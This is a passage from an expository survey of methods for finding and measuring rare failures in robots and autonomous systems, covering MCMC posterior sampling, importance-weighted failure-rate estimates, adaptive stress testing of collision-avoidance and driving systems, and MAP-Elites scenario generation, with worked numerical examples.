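RoCUS draws its samples with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard form of MCMC:

1. Pick a random scenario, run the robot in it, and calculate the scenario's weight.
2. Change the scenario a little, for example by moving each obstacle, and run the robot again.
3. Divide the new weight by the old one. If the result is 1 or more, move to the new scenario. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the result.
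4. Record the current scenario, even if it hasn't changed, and return to step 2.

If some changes are easier to propose in one direction than in the other, the algorithm adjusts the ratio in step 3 to compensate.

In the car example with σ = 0.5, the ratio for a move from the pedestrian to the farm animal is 0.001/0.0068, or about 0.15, so the chain accepts this move about 15% of the time. It always accepts the reverse. If it proposes both moves equally often, in the long run it samples the pedestrian nearly seven times as often as the farm animal, which matches the table. The algorithm doesn't require the total weight of all possible scenarios, which would be impossible to calculate for any realistic problem.

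The first samples depend on where the chain started, so users normally discard some of them. Neighboring samples are also similar, and keeping only every tenth one, for example, reduces the repetition.

Some controllers make random choices, so the same scenario can lead to different runs. RoCUS therefore samples the controller's random numbers along with the scenario. The two determine the run, and the algorithm changes both, then accepts or rejects them together. One controller that Zhou and colleagues tested builds its path from random points and may use any number of them, so the program generates new points only when the controller needs them.

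So a robot may move jerkily in an ordinary room because of an unlucky series of random numbers. Before attributing the jerkiness to the room, a reviewer should rerun the scenario with new random numbers to see whether it happens again. The same method can cover randomness in the environment, such as where an object ends up after a push, but Zhou and colleagues tested it only in predictable environments.

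### What the samples revealed

In their first test, Zhou and colleagues compared three controllers for a simulated robot that had to cross an arena from the lower left to the upper right, with obstacles scattered in between. The first was a planner that grew a tree of random paths until one reached the goal. The second was an imitation learner, a neural network trained on smoothed versions of the planner's paths. The third was a dynamical system, which used a formula that pulls the robot toward the goal and bends its course around obstacles. The researchers searched for obstacle layouts in which the robot stayed as close as possible to a straight line.

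The samples for the planner and the formula were mostly symmetrical, as expected, but the imitation learner usually passed the obstacles on the left. A sampling chain stuck in one region could produce the same pattern, so Zhou and colleagues restarted it many times, and the bias remained. Nothing in the network's design favors either side, so they attribute the bias to the training data or chance events during training.

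The obstacles also sat surprisingly close to the imitation learner's path. The smoothing had pulled the training paths tight around the obstacles, and the network had learned to pass close to them. The formula keeps bending the robot's course around an obstacle even after the robot has passed it, so obstacles at both ends of the diagonal helped keep the robot near the line. Both behaviors could cause collisions on a real robot with imprecise motors.

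A single clip of a robot passing an obstacle on the left wouldn't have looked odd. Zhou and colleagues made the bias visible by drawing many sampled paths over ordinary ones in a different color. They also mapped where obstacles were more or less common than in the prior. Reviewers therefore have to read plots of many runs, which takes more skill than watching clips.

In the second test, a robot arm with seven joints, mounted at the side of a table, had to reach targets to the left or right of a divider. The dynamical-system controller succeeded less than 15% of the time, even though it always succeeded when it moved only the hand and ignored the rest of the arm. Zhou and colleagues sampled targets for which the hand finished as close as possible to the goal, and all of them were on the left. The controller kept the hand clear of the divider, but the forearm or elbow could catch on the divider's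 edges, and the arm's shape made this more likely on the right.

The original controller treated the divider as 7 to 10 centimeters larger than it was, to leave room for the hand. Zhou and colleagues increased this margin to 20 centimeters and describe the improvement as drastic. When they sampled again, the most successful runs were on both sides of the divider.

They also report each behavior's average in ordinary runs and in the samples. The learned controller is the imitation learner in the arena and a reinforcement-learning policy on the arm.

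| Behavior and target | Dynamical system | Learned controller | Random-tree planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena: jerk, near 0 | 0.00184 → 0.00146 | 0.00070 → 0.00032 | 0.00042 → 0.00028 |
| Arena: distance from straight line, near 0 | 0.256 → 0.084 | 0.378 → 0.301 | 0.470 → 0.162 |
| Arena: legibility, minimum | 0.819 → 0.650 | 0.877 → 0.784 | 0.798 → 0.669 |
| Arena: distance from obstacles, near 0 | 0.309 → 0.229 | 0.262 → 0.218 | 0.312 → 0.241 |
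| Arena: distance from obstacles, maximum | 0.309 → 0.611 | 0.262 → 0.387 | 0.312 → 0.442 |
| Arm: distance from straight line, near 0 | 0.980 → 0.913 | 0.858 → 0.762 | 1.223 → 0.897 |
| Arm: distance the hand travels, near 0 | 0.934 → 0.623 | 0.958 → 0.691 | 3.741 → 1.192 |

Legibility here means how well an onlooker could guess the robot's goal from its movements. Every average moved in the intended direction, but by very different amounts. In the arena, the dynamical system's distance from the straight line fell by about two-thirds, and the imitation learner's by a fifth. On the arm, the dynamical system's distance fell by 7%. So even when a search works, its samples may look much like ordinary runs.

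### Why not keep the most extreme runs?

A much simpler method is to run the robot in N random scenarios and keep the k runs that show the behavior most strongly. Zhou and colleagues argue that the result depends too much on N and k. In the earlier car example, using more computing power to run more scenarios gives the reviewer less variety. A reviewer who keeps the top 10 of 100 runs can expect about five pedestrians and five clear roads. The top 10 of 1,000 will include about nine pedestrians and one farm animal, and the top 10 of 10,000 will probably be nearly all farm animals.

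Similarly, when N was small compared with k, the arena layouts barely showed the open diagonal corridor that lets the robot drive straight. When N was large, the corridor was completely clear, but the telltale obstacles at its two ends had disappeared. Top-k selection also treats every run above its cutoff as equally important and discards any run that falls just short, while posterior sampling makes a run more likely to appear the closer it gets to the target.

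These are good arguments against top-k, but a stronger alternative to RoCUS would be to keep all N random runs and draw from them in proportion to the same bell-curve factor that RoCUS uses. This would aim at the same posterior without the risk of a chain getting stuck. Researchers could run all the scenarios in parallel and reuse them for any behavior they thought of later, whereas RoCUS needs a new chain for each behavior. With α = 0.01, 10,000 random runs would provide roughly 100 useful ones, which is plenty for most reviewers. With α = 0.0001, they would provide only about one, so a chain that concentrates on promising scenarios would be much more attractive.

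Zhou and colleagues also rightly say that top-k is inefficient because it discards N − k runs, but they discarded the first 5,000 of their own 10,000 samples. The other 5,000 included near-duplicates, and also exact repeats because the chain records the current scenario again whenever it rejects a change.

### Where "likely" comes from

Whether the samples are representative depends on the prior. In a farming region, the car might have a 2% chance of meeting an animal and a 0.5% chance of meeting a pedestrian. With those probabilities and σ = 0.5, the farm animal's share of the samples rises from 13% to about 97%. If whoever wrote the prior never thought of farm animals, the prior gives them zero probability and no chain will sample one.

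Zhou and colleagues consider it an advantage that users have to state the prior explicitly, because this lets them test a robot for a place unlike the one where its developers trained it. This is reasonable, but somebody still has to know what that place is like. In the experiments, the prior was just a convenient one that scattered 15 obstacle points evenly over the middle of the arena and spread the arm's targets evenly over two box-shaped regions. The results show that RoCUS can find scenarios that are likely under a given prior, but not that anyone can write a good prior for a hospital or a city street.

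Booth and colleagues had to learn the prior for their digit and clothing images from data, using generative models that can leave out some kinds of image. They add that MCMC in high-dimensional spaces is an unsolved problem and that their method works only when a fairly short list of numbers can describe each image.

MCMC can also be slow to mix, which means the chain takes a long time to move from one group of good scenarios to another. A chain that changes the road a little at a time might reach scenarios with a pedestrian and stay among them, because reaching those with the farm animal means crossing a long stretch of scenarios in which the car barely swerves. Zhou and colleagues plotted the behavior over several chains and saw it settle quickly. This is reassuring but not conclusive, since a chain stuck in one group of scenarios can look just as settled.

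For the arm, the gap between the left and right regions was about as wide as a typical step, so the chain could jump across. With much smaller steps, it might have stayed on the side where it started, and Zhou and colleagues might have mistaken a failure of the search for a flaw in the robot. Restarting from several different places, as they did for the imitation learner, is a sensible precaution.

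Each sample also requires a full run of the robot. Collecting 10,000 samples took Zhou and colleagues one to three hours on an ordinary computer with one graphics card, or about 0.4 to 1.1 seconds per sample. If a detailed driving simulator needed a minute per run, the same search would take about a week. Running several chains at once shortens the search, but each chain has to discard its own early samples.

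### Does it build better mental models?

Zhou and colleagues write that RoCUS "enables humans to build better mental models of robot controllers," but neither the main text nor the appendices include a user study to test this. The last appendix leaves the design of a user interface to future work. Only the researchers demonstrably learned anything, and they had set up the controllers and already understood how they worked. Someone who didn't know that the formula bends around obstacles it has already passed might not be able to make sense of the same map.

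The best evidence that the samples are useful comes from the arm, where they led to a specific repair that worked. But ordinary runs would probably have revealed the problem too. If the controller succeeded 10% of the time, 200 random targets would give about 20 successes, enough to notice without Bayesian statistics that they were all on the left. The imitation learner's habits are more subtle, so RoCUS may have helped more there.

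Like any clips found by search, the samples can also mislead a reviewer about how often the behavior occurs. Estimating that frequency requires separate methods. Showing α next to the clips would help, and so would including some ordinary runs for comparison.

### Newer samplers

Several later methods aim to sample from the same posterior faster. Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, sample whole failure trajectories using gradients, which indicate how a small change in each part of a trajectory would affect the result. *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (2023) reports that sampling with gradients converged more than twice as fast as sampling without them.

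*RADIUM* (Dawson, Parashar and Fan, 2024) extends that work. It weights each scenario by its prior probability and the severity of the failure. Above a chosen threshold, extra severity adds very little weight, so the search doesn't concentrate on the single worst failure. To avoid getting stuck, the search starts by sampling from the prior alone and gradually increases the weight on severity. In the car example, it would start with mostly clear roads and shift toward pedestrians and farm animals, with a better chance of finding both.

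RADIUM also repairs the controller and looks for new failures after each round of repairs. Dawson and colleagues point out that old failures become outdated once the controller changes, so a system that handles all of them may still fail in other ways. Clips that a reviewer saw before an update become outdated for the same reason.

Dawson and colleagues tested a repaired driving controller on a one-tenth-scale car in 20 scenarios drawn from the prior, and it failed a fifth as often as the original. Failures that the search had predicted in simulation also occurred on the real car. The main practical obstacle is that the method requires a simulator that can calculate gradients. They had to write their own, including the part that renders the camera's view. They also provide a version that works without gradients, but it generally did worse on the problems that didn't involve a camera.

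Training a model to produce failures directly avoids the need to run a long chain for each new situation. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) does this with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic examples. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) applies the idea to two cars at an intersection and generates sensor errors that lead to a collision. *Fail2Progress* (2025) starts from a real robot's past failures and generates similar simulated ones for retraining, using a method that can cover several separate groups of scenarios.

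With language models, the scenario is usually a prompt. *BayesPrompt* (2026) applies Metropolis–Hastings to text by replacing, inserting and deleting pieces of a prompt, with a prior that favors natural language. It gets its starting prompt from a model trained to predict the question from the answer, because a chain that starts from a poor prompt could take far too long. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) train a model to write prompts whose distribution approximates the posterior, instead of running a chain.

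It's hard to know how well such samplers work, because the true posterior is normally unknown. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) found it by brute force for one small language model. They collected 50 million short responses to each of 20 prompts and searched them for seven easily detected behaviors, such as swearing or switching to Chinese. They chose 21 combinations of prompt and behavior, in which the behavior's frequency ranged from about 1 in 10 responses to 1 in 100,000, and checked how closely different samplers reproduced the real examples. Each test uses a fixed prompt, so the benchmark covers only the randomness in the model's responses, not the search for scenarios.

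No method was accurate while using little compute. For example, instructing the model to swear takes little compute, but it produces swearing unlike the kind that occurs naturally, and using more compute to find a better instruction soon stopped helping. The most reliable method was to collect genuine examples and train the model to produce more like them. It outperformed the low-compute methods only after about a million runs, and samplers are meant to avoid that much computation.

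When one prompt asked what "get sandbagged" means, the model swore in about 1 of every 18,000 responses. The genuine examples were usually normal-looking definitions with a swear word in them. A sampler that altered the model's internal activations instead produced strings of gibberish containing the word. Both count as swearing, but a reviewer who saw only the gibberish would have a poor idea of the responses users will eventually see.

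## Finding rare failures and estimating how common they are

Samplers such as RoCUS can show a reviewer what a behavior looks like, but they don't measure how often it occurs. Someone deciding whether to approve the delivery robot needs to know both. Corso and colleagues distinguish between finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Estimating the probability is usually much harder than finding a single failure, because a good estimate has to cover all the ways the agent can fail.

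If failures are rare enough, random testing is impractical both for finding them and for estimating how common they are. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. With random testing, the company would have to test the car for at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that it was worth deploying.

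### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Uesato and colleagues train a failure predictor, a neural network that takes the starting conditions of a run and estimates the probability that the agent will fail. Running this network takes much less time than running the agent, so a program can score thousands of scenarios and then run the agent only in those with the highest estimates.

If an agent almost never fails, running it in random scenarios and recording which runs fail won't produce enough failures to train a predictor. One of their agents, a simulated humanoid whose task is to stay on its feet, fell about once in 110,000 runs. Its entire training took fewer than 300,000 runs, and even that many test runs would give the predictor only two or three falls to learn from.

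So they trained the predictor on failures from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker and fell more often. These examples required no extra data collection because training had already produced them. The predictor's input also includes the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions, since both affect how often it fails.

This method assumes that weak and strong versions of an agent fail in similar situations. An early version of the delivery robot might hit a glass door on 20% of its approaches and the frame of an open doorway on 0.2%. If training makes both collisions 1,000 times rarer, hitting the glass door is still 100 times as likely as hitting the doorframe. The predictor may be badly wrong about the final rates, but it can still guide the search if it ranks the glass door higher.

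To find a failure, the program draws a batch of scenarios from the deployment distribution, runs the agent in the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeats this with a new batch until the agent fails. Drawing new batches keeps the search from getting stuck on a scenario that the predictor mistakenly scored as dangerous. If the predictor were perfect, it would be faster to run the single most dangerous scenario repeatedly.

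Uesato and colleagues tested five agents in each of two simulated domains. In Driving, the agent drove a race car, the starting condition was the shape of the track, and hitting a wall counted as a failure. In Humanoid, the starting condition was a standing pose, and falling counted as a failure. They compared the predictor with random testing and with a simple method that replays the scenarios in which the agent failed during training. The table gives the average number of runs needed to find a failure. Each figure is the median over the five agents, with the range in parentheses.

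| Method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |
| Replaying training failures | No failures found | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) |
| Failure predictor | 5 (3–11) | 33 (19–56) |
| Reduction compared with random testing | 198 times (65–250) | 3,100 times (2,100–3,800) |

The savings in time were smaller, because the tester has to train the predictor first. With training time included, the search was 27 times as fast as random testing in Driving and 61 times as fast in Humanoid, where it cut the expected time from 77 hours to about an hour and a quarter. A tester who wants to find many failures has to train the predictor only once.

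Replaying old failures worked fairly well for most of the humanoid agents. But one agent had learned to handle every scenario the program replayed, though it still fell in others. After replaying the whole list, the program had to go back to random testing.

### Turning searched failures into a failure rate

Tests chosen by a predictor fail far more often than ordinary runs, so their failure rate overstates how often the agent normally fails. Importance weighting corrects for this.

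Suppose a cart is in the doorway on 1% of the robot's deliveries, and the robot hits it on 1% of those deliveries. If the robot never fails otherwise, its true failure rate is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. Random testing would take 10,000 runs on average to produce the first collision.

If a tester puts a cart in the doorway in half of all test runs, 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5% of the runs will have a collision, so the first collision takes 200 runs on average instead of 10,000. But carts are 50 times as common in the tests as in the building, so each collision should get a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. Multiplying 0.5% by 0.02 gives the true rate of 1 in 10,000.

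In general, let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in deployment and q(x) its probability in the tests. After N test runs, the estimated failure rate is

(1/N) × the sum of p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) over the runs that failed.

If the agent fails in scenario x with probability f(x), each run contributes, on average, the sum over all scenarios of q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × f(x). The q(x) cancels, leaving the sum of p(x) × f(x), which is the true failure rate. This works only if q(x) is above zero wherever the agent can fail in deployment.

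Choosing the tests well also makes the estimate more precise. In 10,000 test runs with the extra carts, the tester can expect about 50 collisions, and the estimate will typically be off by about 14%. In 10,000 random runs, the tester can expect one collision and has a 37% chance of seeing none.

The best way to choose test scenarios depends on whether the scenario alone determines if the agent fails. If it does, the tester should ideally run only failing scenarios, in proportion to how common they are. But an agent may fail on one run and succeed on the next from the same starting condition. Suppose scenario x occurs with probability p(x) in normal use, the agent fails in it with probability f(x), and the tester picks it with probability q(x). The variance of the estimated failure rate then depends on the sum of p(x)² f(x)/q(x), which is smallest when q(x) is proportional to p(x) × √f(x).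 For example, if a robot has a 1% chance of failing at one door and a 0.01% chance at another equally common one, the tester should test the first door 10 times as often, even though the robot is 100 times as likely to fail there. Since the true f(x) is unknown, Uesato and colleagues use a predictor's estimate of it.

In Driving, getting within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time took 750 runs with the predictor and 11,000 with random testing. In Humanoid, it took 15,000 and 510,000. The predictor therefore cut the number of runs by factors of about 14 and 34, much less than the factors of 198 and 3,100 for finding a single failure. This makes sense because an estimate has to sample enough of all the agent's weaknesses, whereas a search can stop at the first one it finds.

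A reviewer choosing between versions of an agent could also use these estimates. Uesato and colleagues took 50 versions of a humanoid agent from different points in its training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. With the predictor, they could pick a version that was more than three times as reliable. Reliability went up and down during training, so the last version wasn't necessarily the best.

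### Failures the predictor has never seen

The main weakness of this approach is that the final agent may fail in ways that its weaker versions didn't. For example, the delivery robot might switch late in training from relying on a laser scanner, which works in the dark, to relying on its camera. The predictor's training data would then contain no failures in dark hallways, so it might rate them as safe.

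Suppose the lights are off on 1% of deliveries, and the robot crashes on 5% of those deliveries. Together with the cart collisions, this makes the true failure rate 6 in 10,000. The tester follows the predictor, putting carts in half of the test runs and turning the lights off in only 1 of every 100,000. In 10,000 test runs, the chance of seeing at least one crash in the dark is about 0.5%. The other 99.5% of the time, the estimate is near 1 in 10,000, about a sixth of the true rate.

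If a crash in the dark does turn up, its weight is 0.01/0.00001 = 1,000, and the estimate jumps to about 10%, which is far too high. The average over a huge number of repeated tests would be right, but the estimate from a single test can still be far off. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance weighting to the outputs of language models, calls this problem under-coverage.

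Large weights are a warning sign of a poor test distribution, as Corso and colleagues suggest, but in this example the tester will almost certainly never see the large weight, and the results will look fine. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes a similar case in a test problem with three separate groups of failures, where an existing sampler missed the third group and gave a biased estimate. The paper proposes a test distribution with heavier tails, which tries unusual scenarios more often.

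Uesato and colleagues reply that a predictor trained on weaker agents will usually overestimate the danger, which is safer than underestimating it. Their Humanoid predictor also gives higher failure probabilities to scenarios unlike any in its training data, so those scenarios get tested more. This helps with a strange pose, but it wouldn't help with the dark hallway if earlier versions of the robot had driven through it safely many times.

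Their other reply is to run random tests alongside the guided ones. The tester uses the random estimate if the random tests find several failures, and the guided estimate otherwise. At worst, this takes twice as many runs as random testing alone. In the example, half of the 10,000 runs would be random, and about 50 of those would be in the dark. The tester would have about a 92% chance of seeing at least one crash in those 50 runs and so discovering the problem.

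The rule for choosing between the two estimates could still fail, because a tester who sees only one or two crashes might decide that this isn't "several" and report the guided estimate. It would be better to treat all 10,000 runs as coming from one mixed distribution. Every scenario then has at least half its normal probability of appearing in the tests, so no weight can be above 2, and a single crash can't raise the estimate to 10%.

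But random tests are only likely to reveal unexpected failures that are fairly common. If the crashes in the dark happened once in a million deliveries, 5,000 random runs would have a 0.5% chance of including one. Uesato and colleagues checked their estimates against 5 million random runs in Driving and 20 million in Humanoid, and the two agreed well. This is good evidence that their predictors didn't miss any major group of failures in those two domains, but anyone who can run that many random tests doesn't need the predictor.

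### Choosing disturbances step by step

Adaptive stress testing can control what happens later in a run, such as a pedestrian hesitating at the wrong moment, while a predictor that looks only at starting conditions can't. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a search over disturbances, the random events that affect an agent during a run, including gusts of wind, sensor errors and the movements of other vehicles. A second program acts as the agent's opponent and picks a disturbance at every step.

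With enough freedom, the opponent can nearly always cause a failure. An oncoming car can swerve across the road at the last moment, and no driver could avoid it. To find failures that are more relevant, Lee and colleagues look for the most likely path to one. If p(xₜ | sₜ) is the probability of disturbance xₜ in state sₜ, the objective is to

maximize p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × …, provided that the run ends in a failure.

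The opponent learns to do this by reinforcement learning. Its reward at each step is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so less likely disturbances bring a larger penalty. If the run ends without a failure, the opponent receives a further penalty that grows with how far the agent was from failing, measured, for example, by the closest distance between two aircraft. This penalty lets the opponent improve before it has found any failures.

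For example, three disturbances with a probability of 0.2 each have a total log probability of −4.8. Two ordinary disturbances with a probability of 0.9 each and one violent swerve with a probability of 0.001 have a total of −7.1. If both sequences cause a crash, the search should return the first, which is more likely.

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. The opponent controlled what the pilots did when they weren't following the system's instructions. In 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, it found a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found none.

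In one of these near-collisions, the system told a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the pilot took to respond. The pilot then climbed toward the other aircraft from below. In another, with three aircraft, the system told all of them to climb at the same rate, so they got closer without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

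The 18% is not a failure rate, because the encounters started from positions likely to lead to trouble and the opponent then acted to make them worse. When other researchers ran a later version of ACAS X through nearly six million simulated encounters, about 1.7 in 10,000 ended in a near-collision. Reviewers who see the 18 clips should also see that rate.

Even the most likely failure may be extremely unlikely, and its estimated likelihood is only as accurate as the model of the disturbances. Some of the near-collisions required a pilot to accelerate suddenly toward another aircraft. Lee and colleagues think these are even rarer than their model estimates, because the simulator left out the early alerts that make pilots aware of nearby traffic.

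Lee and colleagues' opponent used tree search, which tries many sequences of disturbances and spends more time on the promising ones. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely to occur, and found them more efficiently than tree search. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) trained an opponent to steer several ships toward one with a collision-avoidance system. The opponent still worked when they replaced that system with another version, so testers may not have to start over after every update.

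The most informative recent test used a commercial self-driving truck system. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a car cutting in front of the truck and added errors to the truck's estimate of the car's position. They compared random errors with errors from adaptive stress testing and from a diffusion model trained to generate errors that cause failures. The last two methods each had 1,000 training runs before the final test.

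| Method | Test runs | Share ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 3.1% |

Adaptive stress testing found more than 280 collisions, which tended to follow a single pattern. The diffusion model found only nine, but they were more varied and much more likely under the assumed distribution of sensor errors. Although the truck's brakes couldn't have prevented four of the nine, a reviewer would probably still learn more from them as a group than from the larger set.

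Warner and colleagues also sorted the collisions from adaptive stress testing into three typical patterns of sensor error, and replaying these patterns caused collisions in every scenario they tried. This could save reviewers a lot of time. But the team assumed the largest errors a safety requirement would allow instead of measuring a real sensor's errors, and nobody has yet checked whether the same patterns cause problems on a real truck.

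### What it means when a search finds nothing

The 2,000 random runs without a collision can be used to put an upper limit on the truck's failure rate. If an agent fails with probability p in each independent run, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. So with 95% confidence, the failure rate is below about 3/n. For the truck, that limit is 0.15%, or 15 collisions in every 10,000 such maneuvers. To show with the same confidence that the delivery robot fails less than once in 10,000 deliveries, a tester would need about 30,000 random runs without a failure.

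An adaptive search that finds nothing gives no such bound. It might spend 10,000 runs moving a chair around the lobby because the robot once almost hit it there, and never try the elevator, where the robot fails. Böhme explains in *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018) that the usual statistics assume independent tests from a fixed distribution, while an adaptive search uses earlier results to choose later tests. When Lee and colleagues' search returned no near-collision for an encounter, they couldn't tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one.

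Further assumptions can produce a bound, but its size depends heavily on them. If the tester who puts carts in half of the runs sees no failures in 10,000 independent runs, the failure rate in the tests is below about 3 in 10,000. If the robot can fail only when there is a cart, multiplying by the weight of 0.02 gives a bound of 6 in a million for real deliveries. If the robot might also fail without a cart, the weight for runs without one is 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, and the bound rises to about 6 in 10,000. That is 100 times the first bound and twice the bound from 10,000 random runs.

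*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with guarantees for a limited number of weighted samples. But such guarantees don't cover conditions that the tests can't produce. Böhme gives the example of an Android app that fails only when the battery is low. A testing program that can't simulate a low battery will never find the failure, no matter how long it runs or whether its tests are random.

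Booth and colleagues checked their digit sampler by trying it on a system with a known fault, and the same check is useful here. If a search finds a planted fault within 50 runs, and then finds nothing in 5,000 runs of the real robot, the robot probably doesn't have a fault of that kind, though it could still have a different one.

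## Generating varied levels, layouts and starting positions

A search teaches a reviewer little if it keeps finding the same kind of failure, as adaptive stress testing did with the truck, and even less if it returns only the worst scenario. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020) gives the example of a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. The worst scenario is a user who always pushes the joystick the wrong way, which is easy to find, unlikely to happen, and surprises no one. A designer would rather know how unsteady the steering can get before the arm goes to the wrong object, or how far apart two objects have to be for the arm to tell which one the user wants.

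Quality diversity search is a family of methods for answering such questions. The user picks a score, as in any search, and a few features, which are measurable properties that should vary between scenarios. The search then looks for the highest-scoring scenario for each combination of feature values.

### How MAP-Elites fills a grid

MAP-Elites is a simple and popular version. It divides the range of each feature into intervals to form a grid of cells, and keeps the highest-scoring scenario found so far in each cell.

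Suppose two bottles stand on a table and a simulated user steers the arm toward one of them. The arm guesses which bottle the user wants and helps by moving toward it. The score is the time it takes to reach the right bottle, up to a limit of 10 seconds, so a high score is bad for the user. One feature is the distance between the bottles. The other is noise, meaning how far the steering strays from a straight path. The search begins with a handful of random scenarios. With only nine cells and invented numbers, the grid might then look like this:

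| Distance between bottles | Low noise | Medium noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 cm | empty | 7 s | 9 s |
| 10–20 cm | 4 s | 6 s | empty |
| Over 20 cm | empty | 5 s | empty |

From here, the search repeats four steps:

1. Pick a filled cell at random. Suppose it's the one with 7 seconds.
2. Change its scenario slightly by moving each bottle and adjusting the steering.
3. Run the new scenario and measure its score and features. Suppose the arm runs out of time at 10 seconds, the bottles are 8 cm apart, and the noise is now low.
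4. Find the cell for those features. If it's empty or holds a lower-scoring scenario, put the new scenario there. Otherwise, discard the new scenario. Here the cell is empty, so the new scenario goes in.

The next round might pick this new scenario and move the bottles to 12 cm apart. If the arm now takes 8 seconds, the result replaces the 4 in the cell below. In this way, a failure in one cell can lead to failures in neighboring cells that random scenarios would rarely produce. After thousands of rounds, the grid might look like this:

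| Distance between bottles | Low noise | Medium noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 cm | 10 s | 10 s | 10 s |
| 10–20 cm | 8 s | 10 s | 10 s |
| Over 20 cm | 4 s | 5 s | 7 s |

Researchers usually report coverage, the share of cells that contain a scenario, and the QD-score, the sum of the scores in all the cells. Here coverage rises from five of the nine cells to all nine, and the QD-score rises from 31 to 74.

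Each entry in the grid is the worst result found in its cell, not the average. A 10 may come from one arrangement in a thousand, and a 4 means only that the search hasn't found anything worse yet. The grid is therefore only tentative evidence that the arm works well when the bottles are more than 20 cm apart.

*From Admission to Retention* (Calamita, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) compared picking cells at random, as in step 1, with favoring the entries that seemed most likely to lead to lasting additions to the collection. In tests with simulated robots, a moderate preference for those entries did no better than random choice, and a strong one did worse.

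### A robot arm that guesses what its user wants

Fontaine and Nikolaidis used MAP-Elites to test hindsight optimization, a published algorithm they had found reliable in many settings. The algorithm estimates the probability that each bottle is the user's target and updates these estimates as the user moves the joystick. The arm's movement is the sum of the user's command and the algorithm's command to move toward the likely targets.

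Each scenario specified the positions of two or three bottles in a 25 by 20 cm area, plus five numbers that shifted points on the user's path sideways by up to 5 cm. The score was the time taken, as in the example above, but the grid was much finer, with 25 intervals for distance and 100 for noise. Another version of the grid replaced noise with the user's rationality, an estimate of how consistently the commands pointed toward the goal.

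The experiment compared MAP-Elites with random search and with CMA-ES, an optimizer that repeatedly samples scenarios and shifts its sampling toward those with the highest scores. Each method ran five trials of 10,000 scenarios, and each trial took about 20 minutes on a 64-core processor. The table shows the average coverage.

| Features | Random search | CMA-ES | MAP-Elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and rationality, two bottles | 22.3% | 24.8% | 62.8% |
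| Distance and noise, two bottles | 48.4% | 38.9% | 63.0% |
| Distance and noise, three bottles | 41.9% | 34.5% | 57.4% |

Random search spreads the settings evenly but not the features, a problem that applies well beyond the bottle example. Two randomly placed bottles are usually a medium distance apart and rarely in opposite corners. Five random shifts are hardly ever all close to zero, so random search almost never tries a nearly perfect user.

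In the grid with distance, noise and two bottles, CMA-ES found slightly more severe failures on average than MAP-Elites or random search, but they covered a much smaller part of the grid. Dividing the QD-score by the number of filled cells gives about 7.6 seconds per cell for CMA-ES, 7.1 for MAP-Elites and 6.4 for random search.

Predictably, the arm often went to the wrong bottle when the simulated user's steering was very noisy. More surprisingly, it also failed with a nearly perfect user when one bottle stood right behind the other. The arm stopped at the front bottle and stayed there, even though the user kept steering toward the one behind.

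Fontaine and Nikolaidis found two causes in the code. The algorithm assumes that users try to reach their goal at low cost, and it assigns a constant cost when the arm is far from a bottle but a smaller one when the arm is close. As the arm came near the front bottle, the cost of reaching that bottle dropped sharply, so the algorithm's estimate of the probability that the user wanted it rose to almost 1. After Fontaine and Nikolaidis removed the reduction, the arm reached the correct bottle in this scenario and in one with noisy steering.

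The other cause was the simulated user, whose commands got weaker as the arm neared the next point on the path, where the algorithm's pull toward the front bottle canceled them out. A real user could free the arm by pushing the joystick all the way, but would have to work against the robot's pull. The timeouts are therefore partly due to how the researchers simulated people. They reproduced some of the scenarios on a real arm with a real joystick, so the failures weren't just an artifact of the simulator.

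They also tested a simpler algorithm that blends the user's commands with the robot's. If the user steers around the left side of an obstacle and the robot steers around the right, the blend of two safe paths can go straight into the obstacle. Theoretical work had already predicted this failure, and the search found concrete examples.

### Replacing most simulations with predictions

Thousands of runs are impractical when each takes minutes rather than a few seconds. Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023), in *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, therefore train a surrogate model, a neural network that quickly predicts how a run will turn out. Unlike a failure predictor, it predicts the features as well as the score, because the features determine which cell a scenario belongs in.

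The network first predicts which parts of the workspace the person and the arm will pass through, then uses these maps to predict the score and features. The full method goes as follows:

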